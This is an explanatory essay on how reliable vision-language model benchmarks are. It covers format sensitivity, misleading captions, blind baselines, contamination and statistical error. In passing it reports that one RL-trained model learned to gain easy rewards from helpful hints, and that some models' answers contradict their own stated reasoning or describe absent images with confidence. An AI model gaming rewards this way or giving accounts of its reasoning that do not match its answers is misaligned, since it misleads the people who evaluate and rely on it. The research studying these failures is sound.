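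Guessing alone should not change the ranking of models, because a model with a higher k also has a higher expected multiple-choice score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings of seven models on the same questions in both formats. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was 0.67 and 0.52 on two tests with high-resolution images, but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, which also requires general knowledge. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.09 means that only about 55% of pairs of models were in the same order in both formats.

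Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the judge came from the same family as some of them. Even so, the A-OKVQA result is hard to explain by guessing. The layout of the options mattered a great deal on that test.

### Brackets, letters and commas

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote each multiple-choice question in 48 formats, combining four sets of labels (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the options so that a model's preference for the first or last one would not distort the results. LLaVA-OV's accuracy on A-OKVQA differed by nearly 50 points between two of these formats, which moved it from second-last to first place.

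Part of the cause is how the software splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears as its own token. The model then has to answer with a label it has not seen in that form. When this happened, average accuracy was 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 31 lower for LLaVA-OV and 18 lower for Qwen2-VL. Accuracy did not fall for Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4. For Gemma 3, the letter was always a separate token.

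The format still affected the newer models, but less. On one of the high-resolution tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% depending on the format, and it beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats when both models were given the same one. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. A developer who changed the punctuation between two tests could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the model.

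The researchers also tried to fix this by finding each model's best format on one benchmark and using it on the others. Accuracy on A-OKVQA rose by 41 to 65 points for the three models that had lost the most from the missing letters. On the other benchmarks, the average change was at most one point, and some models did slightly worse.

### Misleading captions and wrong reasoning

A more demanding test adds text that contradicts the image. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study from Apple. If a photograph showed a cat to the right of a sofa, they might add a caption placing the cat on the left, or they might write the opening of the model's chain of thought, including the same false claim, and let the model continue.

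Both kinds of misleading text substantially lowered the accuracy of five open reasoning models, all trained with RL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on five sets of mostly spatial questions. Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust.

The neutral caption "This is an image." made little difference to the open models, and a correct caption raised their accuracy, so the extra text itself was not the main cause of the drops. A warning that the caption might be wrong reduced the harm from false captions but also the benefit from correct ones. The models seemed to follow the latest hint in the text without checking it properly against the image.

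The comparison between open and closed models is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues couldn't write the beginning of a closed model's reasoning, so they put the false reasoning in the prompt and firmly told the model to continue from it. They also left out cases where a closed model gave no answer. The closed models' smaller losses may reflect these differences in method as well as greater robustness.

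A separate test asked models to draw a box around an object, while the misleading text gave the wrong side of the image. The table shows how much of the average overlap between the drawn and correct boxes each model lost:

| Model | Correct boxes without misleading text (%) | Overlap lost, wrong caption (%) | Overlap lost, wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 6 | not tested |
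| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1 | 6 | 22 |
| SpaceR | 75.6 | 39 | 80 |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4 | 13 | 11 |
| Video-R1 | 49.7 | 52 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.7 | 20 | not tested |

When the caption was wrong, three of the four reasoning models lost more performance than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were trained from. RL may have contributed, but their training also included supervised examples, and two of them had become much worse at drawing boxes in general. InternVL3-8B lost 20% without any such reasoning training, so the weakness isn't specific to RL.

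### When the reasoning must match the answer

A model can follow the false reasoning and still give the correct final answer. For example, it might write that the cat is on the left and then choose "right", which is the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to check whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Its judgements agreed with the majority of three people on 91.8% of a sample of 600 responses.

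After a wrong start, many of the open models' correct answers contradicted their reasoning. These models look considerably less robust if such answers are not counted as successes. The models that stayed most accurate when given misleading text also contradicted themselves most often, even on the original questions. Closed models contradicted themselves less often.

Some open models may have gained little from their written reasoning. When the researchers made the five models answer without it, accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of questions about three-dimensional scenes, changed by at most 1.4 points. On about 310 questions that required several steps, SpaceR's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.5% when it skipped the reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored 61.2% before this training.

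Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL themselves. Accuracy rose during training, while agreement between the model's reasoning and its answers generally fell. Adding correct and incorrect captions and reasoning to some training questions brought accuracy with wrong captions close to its normal level. It helped less with wrong reasoning and did not stop the fall in agreement.

Rewarding an answer only if it was correct and matched the reasoning preserved agreement between the two. However, when this reward was combined with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned to earn easy rewards by following the helpful hints and did not learn to recognise the misleading ones. The results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of the training data, so the comparison between training recipes is tentative.

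### What a model can carry from turn to turn

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and goal by acting, and the score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, runs it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it receives, what it can do and what it remembers.

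ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests, which ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The model scored higher at its lowest effort setting in the adapted setup than at its highest in the standard one.

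The two scores measure different things, and neither is definitive. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same interface and also tests whether the model can decide what to write down. The FrozenLake models similarly benefited from a written record of their position. The adapted setup shows what the model can do with the memory its developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra could evidently learn the games, so the 62.7% mostly reflects what it failed to retain or reconstruct between turns.

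ARC Prize does not say whether GPT-6 Astra received the games as images or as text. The model's notes refer to colours by number, such as 8 and 10, which suggests that it received grids of numbers. If so, the results are evidence of how well it learns unfamiliar rules, but they provide very little evidence about its vision.

Models' scores can change greatly when an image shows the same content in a different form. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports a test in which three models had to copy 15 grids of filled and empty cells. Each grid came in two image versions, one showing the cells as typed dots and hash signs and the other as plain squares. The test used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the filled cells and rarely marks an empty one as filled. The models scored 34 to 54 points lower with squares.

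The researchers suggest that models locate things in an image partly by reading it as text. Difficulty counting squares is another possible cause, since the squares had no gridlines. Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban experiment supports the counting explanation, because row and column labels made marked cells much easier to locate.

Images need not be a disadvantage with a suitable harness. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) describes a harness that shows the model each game as images and lets it look back at earlier images in their original form. This harness raised Claude Opus 5.0's score on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games from 40.68 to 100. Because it adds both images and a complete visual memory, the gain cannot be attributed to images alone. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory could account for much of it.

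### Cropping and measuring during the test

A harness can also let a model inspect one image more closely. To read a small label on a hospital chart, for instance, the model could crop the area around it, enlarge it and look again. The AI company Prime Intellect ran an experiment of this kind, published as *Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, according to a Chinese news report (Yang Liang, 2026, *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*).

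The researchers gave several Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring, and tested them on 2,000 visual questions. They recorded how often the models succeeded in one try and in at least one of eight tries. Without the tools, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones in one try but hardly better in eight. With the tools, the Qwen models solved clearly more questions in eight tries, but their one-try accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

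More successes in eight tries do not necessarily mean that a model has gained an ability. If its chance of answering a question correctly is p each time, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in eight = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

Part of the Qwen models' improvement could have come from tools merely making their answers more variable. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. It scores 50% whether it gets one try per question or eight. Another model with a 50% chance on every question also scores 50% with one try, but 99.6% with eight, because only one of the eight needs to be correct.

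GPT-6 Luna's results are more convincing because both measures rose. At its highest reasoning setting, the tools raised one-try accuracy from 57.1% to 63.5% and eight-try success from 75.4% to 82.4%. It also used the tools more often at higher settings. Yet even with tools, it solved many of the questions it had never solved without them in only some of the eight tries.

Tools can also make answers worse, for example when a model crops away the evidence it needs. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of having a tool from changes in the model's own ability, and divide the tool's effect into gain and harm. Separating gain from harm might help explain the Qwen results, since one-try accuracy would stay flat if the tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

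### Success in all three attempts

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) makes consistency part of the score by having each model attempt every question three times and giving credit only if all three answers are correct. It has 161 questions about scientific images, and models can run code and inspect the images with tools.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra had similar best-of-three scores, with each solving around three quarters of the questions at least once. But Kimi solved only 45% of the questions on all three attempts, compared with 63% for Astra. Kimi therefore solved about 30% of the questions on only one or two attempts, compared with about 12% for Astra. This puts average accuracy on a single attempt at roughly 55 to 65% for Kimi and 67 to 71% for Astra.

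The stricter rule also removes most lucky guesses. On a four-option question, three independent guesses include at least one correct answer 58% of the time, but all three are correct only 1.6% of the time.

Inspecting an image more did not always lead to a better answer. One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, which the model has to read from a scale at the side of the image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly after six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but apparently measured the position of the spot's printed label instead of the spot.

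Inconsistency also complicates tests of rewording. If someone asked Kimi each question once in its original form and once reworded, many answers would change even if the wording had no effect. Rosenthal and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random sampling, so that a model would give the same answer to the same prompt. With closed models, repeating the original question several times shows roughly how much the answers vary without rewording.

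### Failure to generalise or poor elicitation

When a small change of format lowers a score, the model may have failed to generalise, or the test may have failed to elicit an ability it has. The missing letters on A-OKVQA are a clear case of poor elicitation, because a different layout, chosen on another benchmark, recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing the model or giving it any information about the answers.

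The results with misleading text fit both readings. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, wrong reasoning reduced the probability of the correct option almost to zero, but adding "But I think" restored much of it. Zhao and colleagues infer that the models still had access to the correct answer. But a model that needs someone else to cast doubt on a false claim is not robust to such claims, even if it could have answered correctly.

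A change of setup can also solve part of the problem for the model. A correct caption raises accuracy by giving away the answer, so the gain is not evidence of hidden ability. Gains from cropping tools are harder to interpret, because the model still has to decide where to look. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that a good harness breaks an unfamiliar problem into steps that each resemble the model's training data. If they are right, the model and harness together can generalise to problems that the model could not solve alone.

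Llama 3.2's failure on TableTest looks more like a failure to generalise. The model could recognise left and right in an image and find a false statement about a written description, but it could not combine the two skills. A prompt telling it to describe the image first might help, but the plan would then come from the person who wrote the prompt rather than from the model.

One way to separate the readings is to choose a single format or harness on one set of tasks and keep it fixed on others. The model probably already had the ability if this recovers most of the lost accuracy everywhere, but it has not generalised across formats if every new format needs its own adjustment. Picking the best of 48 formats on the test itself would not separate the readings, because some formats would score higher by chance.

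A hospital that builds a chart-reading tool may be right to test the model in its best fixed setup, since staff will always use it that way. The developer of a general chatbot needs to know how the model performs across many wordings, including those it handles worst, because the public can phrase the same question in any way.

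## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

The tests described so far mostly rely on a benchmark's questions and official answers being sound. Several teams have audited the benchmarks to check this, because models may be able to answer the questions without the images, and the official answers may be wrong.

### What models score without the image

The simplest audit is to test a model without the images and record its score, the blind baseline. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this score can be high. The wording of the question or its options can give the answer away, or the language model may already know the answer. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026), an audit of 33 datasets, has examples of both. One maths question asks how often Mary writes the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30, which can be answered without the picture. Others ask how many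 stages a mosquito's development has and what colour a toilet is, and a model can correctly answer "four" and "white" without seeing the images.

Yuan and colleagues sent the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, without the images, to five models, eight times each. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which has school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If every question had four options and the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't otherwise answer, they would have answered about 56% of AI2D questions and 35% of MMMU questions correctly without guessing.

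Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, subtract the luck. Their blind gap is accuracy without images minus chance, so a score splits into three parts:

accuracy with images = chance + blind gap + visual gain

They applied this to four benchmarks of questions about videos of traffic accidents. The figures are averages over four VLMs.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Without video (%) | With video (%) | Blind gap | Visual gain |
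|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0 | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0 | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 25.2 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The models scored higher on MM-AU than on SUTD-TrafficQA, although seeing the video lowered their accuracy on MM-AU and raised it on SUTD-TrafficQA. One cause is that MM-AU repeats answers, with a single phrase correct 234 times. When Korkut and colleagues increased the number of frames per video from 8 to 64 and then to 256, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell each time.

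General video benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, tested seven leading models on three of them without the videos:

| Accuracy without video (%) | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

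VideoMME's makers had already removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, so this kind of filter goes out of date as models improve. The team found that models used clues in the wording, drew on outside knowledge, eliminated implausible options, or guessed what a typical video would show and happened to match the real one. They also report that newer and larger models often improved without the video while their visual gain stayed flat or shrank. This doesn't prove that the models' vision has stopped improving, because a question that a model can already answer without the video can no longer add to its visual gain.

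Results of blind tests also depend on how the tester withholds the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in two ways, either telling it that the image was missing and that it should guess, or asking as if the image were attached. The model did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess, so the usual blind test may underestimate what a model can do without the image. When the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, the leading models confidently described an image more than 60% of the time on average.

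Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. These figures include lucky guesses. One of the six, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 70% with the scans would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

A benchmark can avoid high blind scores, at least for now. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them.

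### Training on the test set

A blind test with an untrained model shows which questions it can already answer. It can't show what a model would learn from the benchmark's own habits, such as a favourite answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure this before a benchmark's release as follows:

1. Remove the images and divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
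2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of the parts.
3. Test it on the fifth part. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the probability it gives the correct option. On questions with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close it comes.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, so that the model never trains on a question before answering it.
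5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any of this training, its zero-shot score.

A gain means that the questions contain patterns, unrelated to the images, that help answer other questions in the same benchmark.

| Text-only Qwen2-7B | Zero-shot score | After training on other questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
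| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and MMStar is a collection of questions chosen because they need the image. Without the videos or images, Qwen2-7B scores about 25% zero-shot on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. This is the score expected from guessing, so a zero-shot blind test does not distinguish the two. After training, the scores are nearly ten points apart. Much of VSI-Bench comes from templates, which produce regular answers. For example, over half of its counting questions have the answer 2, a pattern that a model cannot know before training but can learn from a few hundred of the other questions.

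On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions did not help, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues infer that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge. The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. If the score is the share of correct answers instead of the probability of the correct option, MMMU's gain is 5.4 points, about the same as MMStar's. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when the team repeated the procedure. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, so a small gain doesn't show that a benchmark is free of them.

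Developers don't normally train on test questions, but their training data can contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from other scenes using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Because the gain was almost as large without the videos, the 20-point rise is not good evidence of a large improvement in spatial reasoning, though the model may have used the videos for some of it.

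Two of the three spatial tests behind the largest untuned gains in *20/20 Vision Language Models* come from CV-Bench. Its depth questions ask which of two objects is closer, and books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. Testing the curated and uncurated models without the images would show whether curation had taught patterns like this one.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied half a million similar questions first, so we can learn very little about radiology from this result. But it does show that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays.

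### When a rough view of the image is enough

A benchmark can pass the blind test even if models need very little of the image to answer its questions. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) studied POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. With no image, the models fell to near chance. But deleting a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. The accuracy of two larger models did not decline steadily.

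Lan and colleagues consider three explanations. The remaining tokens might repeat what the deleted ones contained, a rough impression of the scene might be enough for POPE, or the language model might fill in what usually appears in such scenes. The first is probably part of the answer, because the encoder mixes information between the squares of the image before the tokens reach the language model.

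To avoid the mixing, they edited the images themselves, using only photographs that contained the object in question. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there after the edits.

| Share of "yes" answers on POPE (%) | Original | Object blacked out | Whole box around it blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 |
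| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 |

Blacking out only the object's own pixels leaves its outline, and a person might well recognise a baseball glove from a black shape on a player's hand. The last column is better evidence, because the box hides the outline too. The team also used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then always "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 63% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 35%. The models seem to rely on the rest of the scene, as Mohammad and Younis found when they erased objects. A model can therefore score well on POPE even if it is poor at checking for the object itself.

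Shortcuts can also be in the image, where blind tests cannot detect them. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, audited benchmarks that test whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable from the text alone or from the image alone. On MM-UPD, a text-only classifier reached 90% accuracy. TUBench's makers had created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells, so an image-only classifier needed only to detect the empty cells, and it reached over 99% accuracy on one type of question.

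### How DatBench rewrites and filters questions

DatBench uses 27 open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters to try to repair existing benchmarks. The first step turns multiple-choice questions into free-response ones, and a language model judges the answers. On AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. With four options per question, the loss of lucky guesses would account for about 15 points of this fall. The other 22 must come from something else, such as hints in the options or a strict judge.

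Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without options. For these, DatBench rotates the options and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer in every rotation, which removes nearly all lucky guesses.

The second step removes questions that models can answer blind, without the image. DatBench removes a free-response question if any of the 27 models answers it correctly blind. It allows more correct blind answers on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. The step removed 72% of the questions in DatBench's "general" category. The free-response rule probably removes some good questions as well. If each model had an independent 2% chance of guessing the answer to a question, at least one of the 27 would guess correctly on 42% of the questions.

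The next step removes faulty questions. If all 27 models fail a question, GPT-5.2 receives it with the official answer and judges whether the label is wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too blurred. This removed 42% of the spatial questions, mostly because of low resolution, and 24% of MMMU-Pro. The DatologyAI Team accept that the judge may sometimes mistake a valid but difficult question for a faulty one. The step can also miss faulty questions, because a question with a wrong label is kept if even one model happens to give the same wrong answer.

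Yuan and colleagues flagged more kinds of question, adding those on which most models agreed on an answer other than the official one and those on which models disagreed widely. Five models then judged each flagged question in two rounds, and people reviewed the ones that the models rejected. Before this check, the team had dropped questions that models could answer blind and those that nearly all models got right. Of the 8,831 questions left, they removed 1,569 as faulty, which is 18% of that set and 7% of the original collection. Filtering out easy questions concentrates the bad labels in what remains, so a benchmark that looks hard after filtering needs more checking of its answers. However, a question that every model gets wrong is not necessarily faulty. People found defects in only 28% of the 695 questions that all 12 of the team's test models got wrong.

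DatBench's last step keeps the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. For each question, it calculates the correlation between answering correctly and a model's overall performance, and gives priority to questions with a high correlation. 40% of the document questions provided about 90% of their total separating power. This correlation can't be calculated for a question that every model fails, so the team reserves up to a fifth of the places for hard questions that the judge has approved.

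This makes testing much more efficient, but it is a poor way to build a test of distribution shift. The method gives low priority to questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones, assuming that they are noisy or leaked, but these questions might instead measure something the stronger models lack. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat InternVL3-14B on photographs with misleading scenes, although it made more errors on ordinary ones. Such a filter could discard the questions that revealed this.

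### Copies, near copies and shared sources

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. A test image can also appear there in a different size or with a new question, and a training image can come from the same source as a test image without being a copy of it.

| What the training data may contain | How to look for it | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
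| The same question and answer | Count shared word sequences | Rewording and translation |
| The same image, resized or cropped | Compare numerical summaries of the images | Copies that the encoder represents differently |
| Other images from the same source | Compare the summaries, then have people check the pairs | Whether the overlap raised the score |
| Unknown, because the data is closed | Look for traces in the model's behaviour | Light contamination |

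*20/20 Vision Language Models* describes a search of the first two kinds. For text, it calculates

containment = word sequences shared with the training example ÷ all word sequences in the test item

where the sequences are usually four words long. Dividing by the length of the test item matters because a training example may bury a test question in a long worked solution. The search covers the question and answer together, since thousands of harmless examples ask "how many bars are shown?". The 0.19% of examples that it removed sounds negligible, but in a collection of 10 million it comes to about 19,000, of which some 6,400 matched MathVista.

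Copied images are hardest to distinguish from images that only share a source when all the images look alike. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared three medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from biomedical papers, which they expect were in the training data of most open VLMs with medical training. In SLAKE, 19.8% of the test images had an extremely close match according to one image encoder and 4.2% according to another. The team inspected all 20 images that met their strict criterion and found that the matches showed the same part of the body from the same angle, but in different patients. An automatic search would have reported these as leaked images. The matches do suggest that SLAKE's scans would resemble such a model's training data, which is a reason not to call them out-of-distribution.

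Xu and colleagues also looked for traces of the text inside the models. If a model has never seen a benchmark, the order in which its makers published the questions should be no more probable to the model than any other order. The test scores the published order and 10,000 random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) ÷ 10,001

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SLAKE, p was 0.0005, so only about four of the random orders did as well as the published one. Older models without medical training showed no preference for the published order, which supports contamination as the explanation. On another benchmark, PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision seemed to prefer the published order, but so did BLIP-2, an older general model, probably because PathVQA lists questions about the same slide together. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical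 and general VLMs preferred the published order, but BLIP-2 did not.

Two other popular detectors, which look for questions that are suspiciously easy for a model, failed because they flagged BLIP-2, the control, as strongly as the medical models. Without the control, the team would have reported contamination that probably wasn't there.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models and often cannot see the probabilities that the ordering test needs. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, propose a test that needs only the model's answers. An image generator changes the picture so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, it changes the speed limit on a road sign and leaves the rest of the picture much the same. A model that reads the sign should still answer correctly, while one that has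 memorised the original answer should fail.

To check the method, the team trained two models on the test questions. Before this training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62% on the original MMStar questions and 78% on the altered ones, which were evidently easier. After three passes through the test, it scored 99% on the originals and 56% on the altered ones. The method detected every contaminated version of both models. Comparing blind scores before and after training missed one, a version of LLaVA whose blind score fell from 19% to 9%.

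Real contamination is likely to be lighter than this. The method flags a model that scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals, but the clean Qwen model scored 16 points higher on the altered ones. If it had memorised a random tenth of the test, it would score about 66% on the originals. Even if it got the altered versions of all those questions wrong, it would still score about 70% on the altered test and pass as clean. A negative result is therefore fairly weak evidence that a closed model has never seen a benchmark.

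### Splitting a ten-point gain

Together, these problems can account for much of an apparent improvement. Suppose a new version of a model scores 70% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the old version scored 60%. An audit finds that 50 of the official answers are wrong. The auditors also run both versions without the images.

| Answers marked correct | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
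| 50 questions with wrong labels | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 950 sound questions, without images | 340 | 380 | 40 |
| 950 sound questions, extra correct with images | 250 | 290 | 40 |
| Total | 600 | 700 | 100 |

Two points of the new model version's ten-point gain come from matching wrong answers in the answer key more often, which might be a coincidence or might mean that the model memorised the key. Another four points can be gained without the images, which leaves four attributable to them.

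Whether those four points are real depends on the size of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, as the stress tests do with clean and altered images. Say the new version gained 180 questions that the old one got wrong and lost 80 that it got right. The standard error of the difference is then

√(180 + 80 − 100² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.6 points

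A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the total gain lies between 6.9 and 13.1 points.

The visual part is less certain because it depends on four sets of answers instead of two. Suppose the image became more helpful on 190 of the sound questions and less helpful on 150, by one answer each time. By the same formula, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6. Better use of images could therefore account for almost none of the gain or most of it. With 250 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −3.2 to 11.2, and the test could not show that the new version uses images better.

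Even this interval is too narrow if several questions share an image, because a model that misreads a chart may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Here, a 50% increase would be enough for the interval to include zero.

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is provided, so the four points attributed to vision are better read as a minimum than as an exact share.

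### The case for keeping imperfect questions

A question that models can answer without the image can still be useful for some purposes. People who use VLMs want correct answers, and knowledge is a legitimate way to get them. A doctor who reads a hospital chart also draws on what usually happens to creatinine after an operation. A benchmark without any questions where knowledge helps would be less realistic for someone choosing a model to read hospital charts.

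But the knowledge has to hold outside the benchmark. Creatinine behaves the same way in every hospital, whereas 2 being a common answer in VSI-Bench does not make it more likely to be right in a user's living room. Even sound knowledge fails on exceptions, and people often consult a chart to find out whether a patient is one.

Imperfect questions may also be good enough for ranking models. Yuan and colleagues discarded 69% of their collection and kept only 15.7% of MMMU. The average score fell by a fifth, but the rank correlation between 27 models' scores before and after this filtering was 0.98. The DatologyAI Team warn that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any set of questions puts models of widely different sizes in roughly the right order. Filtering could still change the order of two models of similar strength.

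Filtering also has drawbacks, especially when the same models select the questions and are tested on them. Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. If three models guessed at random on questions with five options, it would delete 49% of them. In practice, it removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options.

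The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong when answering blind, without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero on them, well below chance. This helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, even with the images. A low score on such a set does not measure how well a model reads microscope images in general, and Asadi and colleagues say the scores are only relative. They also report that the ranking changed on two of three benchmarks after cleaning. In both cases, the two models that changed places finished within about two points of each other on roughly 400 to 500 questions, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

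Korkut and colleagues object that such all-or-nothing rules throw away questions where the video helps. They instead score each question by how confidently text-only models answer it correctly, minus how much the video raises other models' confidence in the right answer. For LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the selection, the visual gain on MM-AU rose from −0.2 to 7.4 points. Only 836 of the 2,453 questions remained, and the blind gap was still 10 points.

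A benchmark's makers should at least name the models they used to filter its questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, excludes questions that were too easy for a set of screening models. It doesn't name those models, and it acknowledges that the effect on the rankings is unknown. If a screening model also appears in the results, its score will be too low, because the screening removed questions that it could answer.

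### From a score to a claim about reasoning

After all these corrections, the four visual points in the example would show that the new version gets more from the images. They could still come from reading labels more accurately, so a developer who claims better reasoning has to test label reading and reasoning separately on the same pictures.

With the sales chart, that could mean asking for the height of each bar as well as the month with the biggest rise. If both versions read every bar correctly but only the new one finds the right month, they differ in how they use the numbers.

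The chart should also come in several versions, with the biggest rise in different months, so that favouring a popular month cannot help. A model that gets one version right and the others wrong has not worked out the answer from the chart. The developer would need a few hundred such charts, with checked answers, to distinguish a gain of a few points from chance. Even then, the result would apply only to bar charts of this kind.

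## New domains and newly written tests

Developers have to test a model on brain scans to learn how well it reads them. When it fails, it may lack specialist knowledge or apply that knowledge inconsistently. Newly written questions about everyday scenes need no specialist knowledge, and their answers are less likely to be in the training data. Recent tests of both kinds have found serious weaknesses but also some very fast improvement.

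### Brain scans in reverse order

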